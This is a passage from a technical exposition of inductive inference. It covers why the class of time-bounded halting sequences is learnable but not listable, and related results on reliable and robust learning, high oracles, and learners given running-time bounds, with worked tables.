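Suppose some computable list of total programs covers B, and write the sequences as the rows of a grid. For each row e and each number x, we compute a number gₑ(x) by searching until one of three things turns up:

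- The row has an entry other than 0 or 1. Then the row is not in B, and we set gₑ(x) = 0.
- The row has a 1 at some member of H. This also rules out B, because a 1 in a member of B means that the program at that place stops, and no program in H stops on its own number. We set gₑ(x) = 0 again, although any number would do.
- The row has a 0 at some place y greater than x, and program y stops on its own number. We set gₑ(x) to its stopping time.

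The search goes through the lists of H and K step by step, checking the row at each number listed. It always ends. If every entry in the row is 0 or 1 and there is no 1 at a member of H, then the row has a 0 at every member of H. The places where the row has a 0 form a computable set that contains all of H. This set must therefore also contain infinitely many members of K, and one of these is greater than x.

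| Row | How the search can end for x = 4 | g(4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 4, 9, … (the squares) | It finds a 4 in column 2 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, … | It finds a 1 at a member of H | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, … | It finds some program after program 4 that stops | Its stopping time |
| 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, … (limit 10 + 2x) | It finds a 0 at place 5, where program 5 stops at step 40 | 40 |

Suppose row e is in B with limit t. The search can't end in either of the first two ways, so it finds a late stop at some place y after x. The stopping time of program y is greater than t(y), which is at least t(x), so gₑ(x) is greater than t(x) for every x. In the last row of the table, for example, the true limit t(4) is 18, and the computed cap is 40. If the search had found the late stop at place 7 first, the cap would be 100, which is also large enough.

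Let b(x) be the largest of g₀(x), g₁(x), …, gₓ(x), as for any list of total programs. If a member of B is in row e, then b(x) is greater than t(x) for every x ≥ e. So b dominates every limit that produces a member of B.

But some total program takes more than b(x) steps on every input x, and its step count never decreases. Like the program that exceeded the bound on step counts, it computes b(x) and then idles for more than b(x) steps. It also counts the steps it took on the previous input, if there is one, and idles until it has passed that number too. The time-bounded halting sequence of this program is in B, so if the list covered B, the sequence would be in some row e. Then, for every x ≥ e, b(x) would be greater than the program's step count on x, which is greater than b(x). This contradiction shows that no computable list of total programs covers B.

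The last step holds for every complexity measure that meets Blum's two conditions. Instead of idling, Stephan and Zeugmann use a self-checking program like the one for the step-count class. This program compares its cost on x with both b(x) and its cost on x − 1, so its cost also rises with every input.

The same argument shows that a part of B is listable exactly when a single computable function dominates a limit for each of its members. If a list covers the part, the function b built from that list dominates the limits of all its members. Conversely, suppose a computable function b dominates a limit for each member. For every program i and number k, we can write a program that uses i's step count as the limit but caps it at the larger of b(x) and k. These programs are all total, even if program i is not. The cap has no effect when k is large enough to cover the finitely many places where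 the limit exceeds b, so the list of these programs covers the part. For example, 2ˣ dominates every polynomial, so the members of B with polynomial limits are listable, although B as a whole is not.

### Dropping the non-decreasing condition

The definition of B allows only step counts that never decrease. Without this condition we get a larger class, which contains a time-bounded halting sequence for every total program. The learner above fails on this class because rule 3 discards correct candidates, so we have to drop that rule. For example, the step counts 10, 50, 14 are now allowed, and a program with these counts finishes on input 2 while it is still running on input 1.

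Suppose a candidate takes 10 + 2x steps on every input x except 4, on which it runs forever. Program 4 never stops, so the data have a 0 at place 4 and no late stop there will ever set a deadline. The late stop at place 5 limits only t(5), since t(4) may be larger. Rules 1 and 2 therefore never remove this candidate, although it gives no value at place 4. With the non-decreasing condition, the learner can discard it after 20 steps, when it has finished on input 5 but is still running on input 4.

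A behaviourally correct learner could repair this candidate by adding the observed terms to its guess as a table. The repair fails if a candidate runs forever on infinitely many inputs where the program at that place never stops either, because a finite table can't cover them all. The learner also can't assume a 0 wherever the candidate is still running, since it doesn't know how long to wait.

Stephan and Zeugmann state that the larger class is not even learnable in the behaviourally correct sense. For ordinary step counts, we can prove this by adapting the argument that no behaviourally correct learner succeeds on all computable sequences. Let L be any learner.

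1. Reserve an infinite set of program numbers q₀, q₁, q₂, … in increasing order, which a program can recognise. At every other place, let the limit be a fixed short time, just long enough to check that the place is not reserved. The bits at these places are then known in advance.
2. Choose the bits at the reserved places so that L goes wrong. Starting from the bits chosen so far, continue with the known bits and with 0s at the reserved places. For each reserved place qₘ along the way, take L's guess from the bits before qₘ and run the guessed program on input qₘ. Do all these runs in parallel. When one of them gives a value, put a different bit at that place, keep all the bits up to it, and start a new search from there.
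3. Let each reserved program qₘ carry out this same construction until it has determined the bit at place qₘ, then idle for a very long time and stop. The recursion theorem lets the reserved programs refer to each other's numbers.
4. Let the limit program also carry out the construction on input qₘ. If the bit is 0, it stops immediately, while program qₘ is still idling. If the bit is 1, it waits until program qₘ has stopped and then stops.

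If every search in step 2 ends, the limit program is total and its time-bounded halting sequence has exactly the chosen bits. The sequence is in the larger class, and L makes infinitely many wrong guesses on it.

If some search never ends, the reserved programs from that point on never determine their bits, so they never stop, and every time limit gives a 0 at their places. The sequence with the bits chosen so far, the known bits, and 0s at all remaining reserved places is in the larger class, because a short time limit produces it, with a finite table for the places already settled. On this sequence, L's guess just before each remaining reserved place gives no value there, so L again makes infinitely many wrong guesses.

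The construction works because the limit can be very long at a reserved place and short again at the next. L can't determine how long the construction takes, and no later bit bounds that time. In B, a late stop at a later place would cap the limit at the reserved place, and the construction would have to finish within that cap.

Whether the larger class is learnable depends on the complexity measure. Stephan and Zeugmann (2002), in *Learning Classes of Approximations to Non-Recursive Functions*, prove that it is not behaviourally correctly learnable for a class of natural complexity measures, but is learnable in the limit for some others. B itself is learnable for every measure that meets Blum's conditions, so the non-decreasing condition makes learnability independent of the choice of measure. Both classes are unlistable for every measure, since the larger one contains B.

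### Listing the candidates and listing the working programs

A procedure can list the programs G(0), G(1), G(2) and so on, and this list includes a program for every member of B. But G(e) is total only if program e is total and its step counts never decrease, so the list also contains programs that run forever on some inputs. This is consistent with the theorem, which rules out a computable list that covers B and contains only total programs.

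We also can't remove the faulty candidates afterwards by testing whether they finish. Zeugmann and Zilles include a general proof of this. Suppose a computable list of programs covers an unlistable class. If some program could decide whether each listed program finishes on each input, we could output 0 wherever a program doesn't finish, and the class would be listable. This applies to every list of candidates for B, including lists designed to make the test as easy as possible.

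The learner avoids the problem because it never has to determine which candidates in the list are total. It only has to discard the faulty candidates that come before the first correct one, and it can use the data to do so. Candidate 3 in the example, with its constant limit of 60, is wrong for the limit 10 + 2x but would be correct if the true limit were 60. Candidate 2 is wrong for every target because it runs forever on most inputs. The learner discards both because they don't fit the data.

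A comparison of four classes of 0–1 sequences shows that the lack of a list of working programs does not by itself decide whether a class is learnable. All four classes have a computable list of candidates.

| Class | Does a list of total programs cover it? | Is it learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Members of B with limits below one fixed computable function | Yes | Yes, by enumeration |
| B | No | Yes, in the limit |
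| Time-bounded halting sequences for all total programs, with ordinary step counts | No | No, not even in the behaviourally correct sense |
| All computable 0–1 sequences | No | No, not even in the behaviourally correct sense |

In the first class, one function gives a deadline for every candidate before any data arrive, so a designer can use it to make every program on the list total. No computable function can do this for all members of B at once. But from any single member we can compute a function that exceeds its limit at every place, using only that member's bits and the programs that stop late. The designer has to make the list without the bits that the learner receives.

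## Checking that the separation does not rest on a special case

The proof that no list covers B uses a set H that no program can separate from the halting set K, so the result might depend on K. It might also depend on how little we ask of a learner, which may guess anything on data from outside its class, or on helpful information in the bits of B. Stephan and Zeugmann tested each possibility.

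### Replacing the halting set

K is enumerable, meaning that some procedure can list its members one after another. Let A be any enumerable set, with a fixed procedure that lists it. The listing time of a member x is the step at which the procedure lists x, and numbers outside A have no listing time. The class U(A) is defined like B, except that a sequence has a 1 at place x if the procedure lists x within the limit t(x). If A is K and the listing time of x is the number of steps program x takes on its own number, U(A) is B.

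Stephan and Zeugmann prove that U(A) is learnable for every enumerable set A. If A is not computable, the learner for B still works once we replace "program x stops" with "the procedure that lists A lists x". The learner relies on infinitely many late stops, which here are members of A that the procedure lists after the limit. These exist for the same reason as in B.

If A is computable, U(A) is listable, so it can be learned by enumeration. For each program i, we write a new program that first checks whether x is in A. If x is not in A, the new program outputs 0. If x is in A, it waits for the step c at which the procedure that lists A produces x, then outputs 1 unless program i stops on x in fewer than c steps. The new program always finishes, even when program i runs forever. The construction fails for K because no program can decide membership in K.

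Stephan and Zeugmann prove that U(A) is not listable for three kinds of set A. If A, like K, is half of a recursively inseparable pair, the proof for B still works because it uses only the other half of the pair.

Simple sets need a different argument. An enumerable set is simple if infinitely many numbers lie outside it but no procedure can list infinitely many of them and nothing else. A simple set has no partner like H, because a finite H is easy to separate from the simple set and an infinite one could be listed, which the definition rules out. The logician Emil Post constructed a simple set, S, in 1944. He numbered all the procedures that list sets and ran them side by side. For each e, he put into S the first number greater than 2e that procedure e lists. Any procedure that lists infinitely many numbers therefore lists a member of S. But only procedures 0 to n − 1 can contribute numbers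 up to 2n, so at least n + 1 of the numbers from 0 to 2n stay outside S. At most n of these are smaller than n, so for every n at least one number from n to 2n is outside S.

A simple set A is hypersimple if, for every computable function g with g(x) ≥ x, there are infinitely many x such that the whole block from x to g(x) lies in A. Post's set is not hypersimple, because the condition fails for g(x) = 2x.

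If A is simple but not hypersimple, U(A) is not listable. A sequence in U(A) has a 0 at every number outside A, so it never has 1s throughout a marked block. In the proof for B, the search through a row could end at a 1 at a member of H, and here it can end at a marked block of 1s instead. A row of 0s and 1s without such a block has infinitely many 0s, and infinitely many of these are at members of A, since otherwise we could list infinitely many numbers outside A. The search therefore finds a late stop, and the rest of the proof is the same.

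### Sets that are neither computable nor high

A set A is high if a program that can look up membership in A can compute a function that dominates every computable function. K is high. The remaining sets, which are neither computable nor high, need a new proof. Suppose A is such a set and some computable list of total programs covers U(A).

1. No row of the list agrees with A at all but finitely many places, because A is not computable. So for every x there is a smallest number h(x) such that each of the rows 0 to x differs from A somewhere between x and h(x).
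2. Let g(x) be the latest listing time among the members of A up to h(x). If a limit never decreases and is at least g(x) at place x, it gives the correct bits of A from x to h(x). The resulting sequence therefore differs from rows 0 to x.
3. A program with answers about A can compute g. Since A is not high, g does not dominate every computable function, so some computable function b exceeds g at infinitely many places.
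4. Some total program has a step count that never decreases and always exceeds b. Its sequence is in U(A). For any row k, there is an x ≥ k with b(x) greater than g(x), and the sequence differs from row k between x and h(x). So it is not on the list.

Here is an invented example for x = 2, where the members of A below 2 have short listing times.

| Place | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
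| Listing time | 12 | 5 | none | none | 40 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Row 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Row 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Row 2 differs from A only at place 6, so h(2) is 6 and g(2) is 40. Any limit that has reached 40 by place 2 gives 1, 1, 0, 0, 1 and differs from all three rows. The proof for B needed a limit that exceeds every limit on the list from some point on. Here the limit only needs to be large at infinitely many places.

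These theorems leave out some high sets, for example those that are also hypersimple. Stephan and Zeugmann showed in 1999 that every noncomputable set has some procedure slow enough to make U(A) unlistable. For the sets left out, they could not rule out that a faster procedure gives a listable class, and they posed this as an open question. The abstract of their 2002 article gives no answer, and the question still appears to be open.

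The difficulty comes largely from requiring limits to be step counts. If any nondecreasing computable function could serve as a limit, then for any list we could build a limit whose sequence differs from every row, taking the rows one at a time. With the limit at v, we search for a new place y where row e has a 0 although the procedure eventually lists y, or a 1 although the procedure has not listed y within v steps. If row e has a 0 there, we raise the limit until our bit is 1. If it has a 1, we leave the limit at v, so our bit is 0. If the search found nothing, row e would agree with A from some point on, and A would be computable. So when A is not computable, no list covers this wider class. The argument doesn't transfer to U(A), because a program whose step count must stay at v may not have time for the search.

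However, the wider class cannot replace U(A), because it is not learnable for K. We can choose programs with known, increasing stopping times and set the limit just above or just below each stopping time, so that the bits at those places encode any computable 0–1 sequence we like.

### Asking for a reliable learner

On data from outside its class, a learner may settle on a wrong program, and its guesses give no sign of the error. On every computable sequence, a reliable learner either settles on a correct program or changes its guess forever. Jain, Kinber and colleagues, in *Learning Recursive Functions Refutably*, show that reliability is equivalent to outputting a special "cannot learn" symbol infinitely often on every sequence the learner fails to learn. They note that this signal is useful in practice because it indicates that the machine or its hypotheses should be modified. But because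 the symbol must appear infinitely often, we cannot be certain at any finite time that the learner will fail.

Identification by enumeration can be made reliable because it eventually discards every listed program that does not fit, but the self-describing sequences have no reliable learner. By the recursion theorem, any computable sequence can be made self-describing by changing at most its first term. Zeugmann and Zilles cite a theorem by Eliana Minicozzi that a reliable learner for a class can be extended to all computable sequences that differ from a member at finitely many places. A reliable learner for the self-describing sequences would therefore yield a learner for all computable sequences, which Gold's theorem rules out.

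Blum and Blum proved that B has a reliable learner, but the learner described earlier is not reliable. One of its candidates gives the bits 1, 0, 1, 1 and then runs forever on every later input. Suppose the data are 1, 0, 1, 1 and then only 1s. The only 0 is at place 1, where program 1 never stops, so there is no late stop. The learner therefore never discards this candidate and settles on it, even though it gives only the first four bits.

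Stephan and Zeugmann repair this with the set H. The new learner checks for a 1 at a member of H or an entry other than 0 or 1, neither of which occurs in B. Once it finds one, it guesses the terms so far without their final zeros, followed by zeros forever. This guess is eventually correct if the sequence ends in zeros, and otherwise it changes infinitely often. If the learner never finds such an entry, the sequence has a 0 at every member of H. Every such computable sequence has infinitely many late stops, and the old rules then discard every wrong candidate. For a set that is simple but not hypersimple, the learner checks for a marked block of 1s instead.

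If A is hypersimple and not high, however, U(A) has no reliable learner. Suppose it had one. Reliable learners, unlike ordinary ones, can always be combined, so some learner L would succeed on U(A) together with all 0–1 sequences that are 1 from some point on. If we append enough 1s to any string of data, L must either change its guess or have a guess that halts on every input seen so far. A computable function bounds how many 1s this takes.

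Because A is hypersimple, we can find a block of the required length inside A beyond any position x, and wait until the procedure has listed all of it. Take a member of U(A) on which L has already settled. If the member has a 0 in the block, that 0 is a late stop, which caps the limit at x. If it has only 1s there, L's final guess must finish on x within a computable time. In both cases, one time bound for all members suffices to compute bit x, so U(A) would be listable. This contradicts the theorem for sets that are neither computable nor high.

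| Set A | Is U(A) listable? | Does U(A) have a reliable learner? |
|---|---|---|
| Computable | Yes | Yes |
| Half of an inseparable pair, such as K | No | Yes |
| Simple but not hypersimple | No | Yes |
| Hypersimple and not high | No | No |
| Hypersimple and high | Open for some procedures | Not covered by these theorems |

### Reliability on sequences that no program computes

We could also require that a learner never settle on a guess when given a sequence that no program computes, since every guess would be wrong. Classes of 0–1 sequences that can be learned under this requirement are again listable. *Refinements of Inductive Inference by Popperian and Reliable Machines* (Case, Jain and Ngo Manguelle, 1994) credits the main step to Blum and Blum.

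Let L be reliable on all total sequences and fix a place x. If L never changes the guess it makes after seeing bit x of a 0–1 sequence, that guess must be correct, so the guessed program halts on x. Therefore, on every 0–1 sequence, either L changes this guess or the guessed program halts on x after finitely many steps. Suppose that for every n there were a string of n bits on which neither event happened within n steps. Each string has only two one-bit extensions, so we could follow such strings into an infinite sequence on which neither event ever happens, which is impossible. So for some n, one of the events happens within n steps on every string of n bits. A program can find the first such n, which we call h(x), by checking all 2ⁿ strings for n = 1, 2, 3, ….

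Once L's guess for a sequence stops changing, the guessed program must finish on x within h(x) steps. The same computable time limit h therefore works for every 0–1 sequence that L learns, at all but finitely many places. As with the listable parts of B, cutting programs off at this limit gives a list that covers all these sequences.

No learner for B can meet this stronger requirement, because B is not listable. For example, the reliable learner for B fails when its data have a 1 exactly at the members of the halting set K. There are no late stops and no 1s at members of H, so the learner never discards a candidate that runs forever on every input. It settles on this candidate or an earlier one. The guess is wrong because no program computes the sequence, which is also why ordinary reliability allows this failure.

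The argument depends on the sequences containing only 0s and 1s. When terms can be arbitrarily large, a string has infinitely many one-term extensions, and a program can't check them all. The class of step-count sequences is not listable, even though its learner eventually discards every candidate that does not fit the data and is therefore reliable on all total sequences.

### Transforming the data

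The self-describing sequences are learnable because of the code in their first term, and deleting that term from each one leaves the class of all computable sequences, which is not learnable. In the 1970s Bārzdiņš proposed using transformations like this to exclude coding tricks. In the version researchers later adopted, a class is robustly learnable if it remains learnable after every computable transformation that sends total functions to total functions. Every listable class is robustly learnable, because applying the transformation to each program on its list gives a list for the transformed class.

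Bārzdiņš conjectured that only listable classes would be robustly learnable. If he had been right, every learnable class outside NUM would depend on information that some transformation can erase. Fulk (2011) refuted the conjecture in *Robust separations in inductive inference*, which first appeared in 1990. Robustness still helps show which theorems depend on codes. According to Zeugmann and Zilles, ordinary learners can learn more if we allow a few errors in the final program, but Fulk showed that this advantage disappears for robust learning. The advantage of allowing one more mind change remains.

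Stephan and Zeugmann prove that B is not robustly learnable for natural ways of measuring the resources a program uses. Since every listable class is robustly learnable, their result also proves that B is not listable under these measures, so it doesn't weaken the separation between learning and listing. The dispute is about whether B is a fair example of learning.

One can argue that the separation does rest on a special case. The late stops in a member of B reveal a bound on its time limit, and the designer of a list lacks this information. If learning depends on a hint that a transformation can destroy, the hint may seem no better than a code deliberately put in the sequence, even though nobody put it there.

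Stephan and Zeugmann conclude the opposite, that the definition of robust learning is flawed. They argue that B is a natural class without self-reference, so a test that excludes it is too strict. They also point out that the test still admits some coding tricks, which they call topological.

Their 2002 article adds that for some artificial measures of cost, B and every class U(A) are robustly learnable. Changing only the measure therefore changes whether these classes are robustly learnable, and only the artificial versions are. This is strong evidence that robustness does not identify natural classes. Because B is not listable under any measure, its robust learnability under the artificial measures is also another counterexample to Bārzdiņš's conjecture for these transformations.

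Stricter versions of the test do not settle the dispute in B's favour. *A Tour of Robust Learning* (Jain and Stephan, 2003) surveys two of them. One of them, uniformly robust learning, requires a single procedure that produces a learner for each transformed class. *Robust Learning* (Case, Jain and colleagues, 2001) showed that only classes with a learner whose guesses always fit the data can pass.

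In hyperrobust learning, one learner must succeed on the class and on everything that primitive recursive transformations make from it. When the learner must settle on a single program, as in learning in the limit, the classes that can be learned this way are exactly the listable ones. Every listable class qualifies because we can list every combination of a program and a transformation. We therefore can't use hyperrobustness to judge whether an unlistable class such as B is natural.

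## Supplying the missing bound on running time

Suppose we try to learn all computable sequences by enumeration, with every program as a candidate. The learner can discard a candidate that gives a wrong term, but it can't safely discard one that is still running, because it has no bound on how long a correct program might take to give the next term.

Let d be a function that dominates every computable function, and suppose the learner can look up its values. The learner checks pairs (p, k), each made of a program p and a number k, in a fixed order. A pair fits if, at every place x seen so far, p gives the right term within d(x) or k steps, whichever is larger. The learner guesses the program in the first pair that fits. If p computes the target, its step count is a computable function, so d(x) steps are enough at all but finitely many places, and a large k is enough for the rest. Some pair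 therefore fits forever, and the learner settles on the first one that does, whose program computes the target.

No program can compute d, because d + 1 would then be computable too, and d would have to dominate it. The learner for class B does not need d, because the late stops in its data cap the time limit. A learner for all computable sequences has to get the bound from elsewhere, and researchers have studied four sources: an outside supply of answers, a restriction on the class, extra information in the data, and proofs.

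### An oracle that bounds every computable function

An oracle for a fixed set A gives a running program correct answers about membership in A. With an oracle for the halting set K, a learner can check whether a candidate program finishes before running it. The learner guesses the lowest-numbered program that gives all the terms seen so far. *Extremes in the Degrees of Inferability*, by Fortnow, Gasarch and colleagues, traces this learner to Gold.

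K is more than the learner needs. A program with an oracle for K can compute a function that dominates all partial computable functions where they are defined, and *Partial functions and domination* (2015) notes that only oracles that can decide K allow this. The learner above only needs to dominate the total computable functions, and the oracles that make this possible are called high. Adleman and Blum (1991), in *Inductive inference and unsolvability*, proved that an oracle makes all computable sequences learnable in the limit exactly when it is high. Some high oracles can't decide K, so this learning problem is strictly easier than the halting problem.

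An oracle is high exactly when it can decide in the limit which programs are total. *Maximal towers and ultrafilter bases in computability* (2021) uses this description alongside domination, and we can convert either ability into the other.

- Given d, make a series of guesses about program e. The n-th guess is "total" if e finishes on all the inputs 0 to n within d(n) steps each, and "not total" otherwise. If e is total, the time it needs for these inputs is a computable function of n, so d(n) is enough from some n on. If e runs forever on input z, every guess from the z-th on is "not total".
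- Given such guesses, compute d(x) as follows. For each program e from 0 to x, run e on x and read the guesses about e from the x-th onwards, until e finishes or a guess is "not total". One of these must happen. Let d(x) be the largest output found. If e is total, the guesses about it are "total" from some point on, so for all large x the search ends only when e finishes, and d(x) is at least e's value.

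The learner at the start of this section proves one half of Adleman and Blum's theorem. For the other half, let L be a learner that consults an oracle A and learns every computable 0–1 sequence. We use L to compute a function g, running two searches for each n.

1. For each 0–1 string σ of length n, show L the string σ followed by more and more 0s, and run its guesses on input n. L learns the sequence σ, 0, 0, 0, …, so one of these guesses finishes. Let t be a number of added 0s, and of steps, that is enough for all 2ⁿ strings.
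2. For each σ and each i smaller than t, do the same with the string that consists of σ, then i zeros, then a 1. Let g(n) be a number of added 0s and steps that is enough for all of these and at least t.

We now show that g dominates every computable function. Suppose an increasing computable function h exceeded g at infinitely many places. Adleman and Blum showed that there is then a computable 0–1 sequence f such that more than h(x) zeros follow every 1 at a place x, and every program for f takes more than h(x) steps at all but finitely many places x.

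L settles on some program e for f. Take an n beyond the point where L settles, with h(n) greater than g(n), and let σ be the first n terms of f. If the next t terms of f are all 0, the data in the first search agree with f, so L's guess there is e, and e finishes on n within t steps. Otherwise those t terms include a 1, and more than h(n) zeros follow it. The data in the second search then agree with f, and e finishes on n within g(n) steps. Either way, e takes fewer than h(n) steps on n, for infinitely many n, which contradicts the choice of f.

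The same threshold applies when the data are random, as with the biased coins, where every ordinary learner fails. *Algorithmic learning of probability distributions from random data in the limit* (2017) shows that an oracle makes the class of all computable probability distributions learnable exactly when the oracle is high.

A less reliable bound does not make the task easier either. Suppose that, for each computable function, the bound has to hold only on a fraction of the inputs, and that this fraction stays above some positive number on all sufficiently long initial segments. Then for every large n, the bound holds at some input between n and 2ⁿ. Its maximum on inputs up to 2ⁿ, as a function of n, therefore dominates every computable function, so the oracle is still high.

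### How often the learner consults the oracle

The learner that uses K never stops querying it, because even after finding the right program it has to confirm that the program halts on each new place. Fortnow and colleagues examined what happens when the number of queries is limited.

No oracle lets a learner learn all computable sequences if the learner can ask only a fixed number m of questions per sequence. The m answers can form only 2ᵐ patterns, so a team of 2ᵐ ordinary learners, each assuming one pattern, would do as well. No finite team learns all computable sequences.

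If the learner may instead ask any finite number of questions about K on each sequence, K does not help. An ordinary learner can replace each answer about K with its current trial and error guess. The learner with K asks about only finitely many numbers, so all of these guesses are right from some point on, and the ordinary learner ends with the same program.

It follows that access to K makes the class of all computable sequences learnable but not listable. Suppose a program with access to K could list total programs that cover all computable sequences. A learner could go down this list and, on any sequence, stop at the first correct program after asking K only finitely many questions. A learner without K could then also learn every computable sequence, which Gold's theorem rules out. By a theorem of Carl Jockusch, which Fortnow and colleagues cite, an oracle makes the class listable exactly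 when the oracle and K together can decide which programs are total.

Behaviourally correct learning is an exception to this pattern. Fortnow and colleagues construct an oracle that is far from high, since its halting problem is no harder than K, but that still lets a behaviourally correct learner succeed on all computable sequences. The learner guesses a program that runs several candidates side by side and outputs whichever value appears first, so the learner needs no bound on any candidate's running time. If a program can list the oracle's members, however, the oracle must be high. Fortnow and colleagues left open which oracles are enough in general.

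### A bound fixed in advance

We can also make the class smaller. Papazov and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning Algorithms in the Limit*, prove that a learner succeeds on all functions computable in polynomial time. More generally, they prove this for any class defined by a computable function Q(c, n) that increases in both inputs. The class contains every function that, for some number c, a Turing machine computes in time proportional to Q(c, n) on inputs of size n. Taking Q(c, n) = nᶜ gives polynomial time.

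The learner numbers the Turing machines by size and keeps a counter C, which starts at 1. It runs machines 1 to C on every input seen so far, for C × Q(C, n) steps each, and guesses the first machine that gives all the right values within that limit. If none does, it raises C by 1 and tries again. Some machine M computes the target within a limit of this form, so C eventually stops rising. From then on, the learner has finitely many machines to choose from, and it settles on one that computes the target.

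A designer can do the same for sequences. The function n × Q(n, n) dominates all the limits, so each of these classes is listable, like the parts of B that one computable function bounds. So some computable sequence lies outside the class, whichever Q we choose.

Papazov and Flammarion's theorem covers functions that are undefined on some inputs, as well as sequences. The learner sees examples in any order, only from inputs where the function is defined, and these may not include all such inputs. It has to end with a program that is correct on the inputs that can occur.

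The method is as slow as enumeration usually is. Papazov and Flammarion point out that a "cheap trick" keeps each guess within polynomial time. The learner stops checking when time runs out and continues after the next example, which spreads the same work over more examples.

### Running times in the data

If the class is not restricted, the examples can include a bound on running time. In Papazov and Flammarion's time-bound observations, each example consists of an input x, the value f(x) and a number a(x) such that the unknown machine takes at most c × a(x) steps on x, for some constant c that the learner doesn't know. They describe a robot that watches a terminal and times each answer. If the terminal performs at most c steps per second, the number of seconds can serve as a(x).

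The learner is almost the same as before, but its time limit on input x is C × a(x). In this invented example, it has seen four inputs.

| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported time a(x) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Limit when C = 4 | 8 | 12 | 20 | 40 |
| Steps of machine 1 | 5 | 9 | 11 | never stops |
| Steps of machine 2 | 1 | 1 | 1, wrong value | 1 |
| Steps of machine 3 | 6 | 30 | 90 | 300 |
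| Steps of machine 4 | 6 | 9 | 15 | 30 |

With C below 4, no machine on the learner's short list passes. With C = 4, machine 1 is still running after 40 steps on input 3, machine 2 is wrong on input 2, and machine 3 is too slow on input 1. Machine 4 passes and becomes the learner's guess.

Machine 3 may well compute the target too, but it would pass only with C = 30, and the learner never raises C that far. The learner therefore settles on a correct machine but not always on the smallest one. Papazov and Flammarion state that it finds the smallest, which the example contradicts, but their theorem doesn't depend on that claim.

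They prove that with these reports a learner succeeds on every function that a Turing machine can compute, including functions without a value on some inputs. The data supply the bound on running time, which no program can compute. The reports can be off by much more than a constant factor. If the source is some other physical device, the theorem assumes that a Turing machine can simulate it with a slowdown bounded by a known computable function. This relaxes the extended Church–Turing thesis, which holds that the slowdown is at most polynomial. A learner can allow for an exponential slowdown just as easily, by using 2^(C × a(x)) as its limit on running time.

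In policy-trajectory observations, the learner sees the symbol that the unknown Turing machine reads at each step, the symbol it writes and the direction it moves, but not its internal state. Papazov and Flammarion compare the learner to a student who watches a teacher write on a blackboard. The number of recorded steps is the exact running time, so these observations provide at least as much information as a time bound.

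It also removes the waiting problem more directly. A Turing machine's internal rules form a finite-state transducer, a device with finitely many states that produces one output symbol for each input symbol. Here the input is the symbol read, and the output is the symbol written together with the move. A transducer always finishes on a finite input. To test a candidate, the learner feeds it the symbols that the unknown machine read and compares its outputs with that machine's writes and moves. A computable list contains all transducers, so ordinary enumeration works.

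Enumeration doesn't use the structure in the records, so Papazov and Flammarion also propose a faster method. It arranges the records as a tree and repeatedly merges the two states that behave most alike. The method doesn't succeed on every machine, but for every total computable function, there is a machine with extra tape symbols whose records let the method learn the function from a polynomial number of examples.

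### How long the examples must be

Papazov and Flammarion then ask how much data a learner needs when the examples are well chosen. A characteristic set for a machine is a finite set of inputs such that the learner's guess is right whenever the data include all of them. They prove that no learner has characteristic sets whose total length we can bound by a computable function of the machine. This holds even if the learner sees full tape records and only has to learn machines that run in linear time.

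For any program T and input w, we can build two machines, Y and N. On an input of length m, both run T on w for m steps. If T has not stopped by then, both machines stop, having behaved identically. If T has stopped, Y outputs 1 and N outputs 0.

Let T be the five-state busy beaver, which runs for 47,176,870 steps on an empty tape. Y and N behave identically on every input shorter than 47,176,870 symbols and differ on every longer one. A learner that handles both can tell them apart only from an input at least that long, so one of the two characteristic sets contains such an input. If we could compute a bound on the sets' length from Y and N, we could compute a bound on T's running time, and so solve the halting problem.

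A fixed procedure can list the linear-time functions, so learning by enumeration bounds the number of times the learner changes its guess. But no computable function of the target bounds how long the learner may take to make its last change.

Papazov and Flammarion suggest that it may be fairer to count the examples and ignore their length, since it is hardly the learner's fault when only a long input can distinguish two machines. They leave open whether an efficient learner could always succeed with a polynomial number of well-chosen examples.

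Later work tries to make such records smaller. Charikar, Kleinberg and Pabbaraju (2026), in *Language Identification with Succinct Machine-Independent Traces*, study learners that see strings from an unknown language with a label on every prefix of each string. The labels come from the language itself, not from a machine that generates it. For an alphabet of k symbols, k + 1 labels are enough to make any countable collection of languages learnable. However, this result only concerns what information is enough, and the learner must be able to find out which strings belong to each candidate language and what their labels are.

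### Time limits that we can prove

A designer with no time reports can still use every time limit that someone has proved safe. In *Making Solomonoff Induction Effective or You Can Learn What You Can Bound*, Zimmermann and Cremers (2012) build a learner for 0–1 sequences on this idea. They choose an axiom system and have a machine list its theorems, some of which state that a particular function is total. Let g(n) be the largest value at n of the functions that the first n theorems show to be total, or 0 if there are none. If the axioms prove no false theorems, g(n) is the maximum of finitely many values that we can compute, so g is a total computable function. They call g the guard function, and it dominates every function that the axioms prove total.

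After the n-th bit arrives, the learner does the following:

1. It derives the n-th theorem and computes g(n).
2. It runs every program of at most n bits that it has not already discarded, until the program has printed n bits or has used g(n) steps.
3. If a program has printed a wrong bit, the learner discards it for good.
4. If a program runs out of time, the learner suspends it. The program has no weight for now but gets another chance at the next bit.
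5. If a program has printed all n bits correctly, it is a candidate. Its weight is 1/2 to the power L + s, where L is its length in bits and s is the number of times it has come back from suspension.
6. The learner scales the weights so that they add up to 1, and uses them to give a probability for the next bit. It cuts off any program that exceeds the guard here too. If there are no candidates, it gives each value probability 1/2.

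Suppose n is 20 and g(20) is 1,000. A program that prints the right 20 bits in 300 steps is a candidate. A program that has printed only 12 bits after 1,000 steps is suspended, even if all 12 are right. A 10-bit program that has come back from suspension three times has weight 1/2¹³, or 1/8,192, before scaling.

The penalty halves a program's weight each time it comes back, so the weight of a program whose running time crosses the guard again and again tends to zero. Without the penalty, such a program would keep returning with its full weight and could disturb the forecasts forever.

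Zimmermann and Cremers call their main result the generator-predictor theorem. Let G(n) be the number of steps a program takes to print the first n bits of a sequence. The learner succeeds on the sequence if, for at least one program that prints it, the axioms prove that some function dominating G is total. Success means that the probability the learner gives to the true continuation, however far ahead we look, approaches 1.

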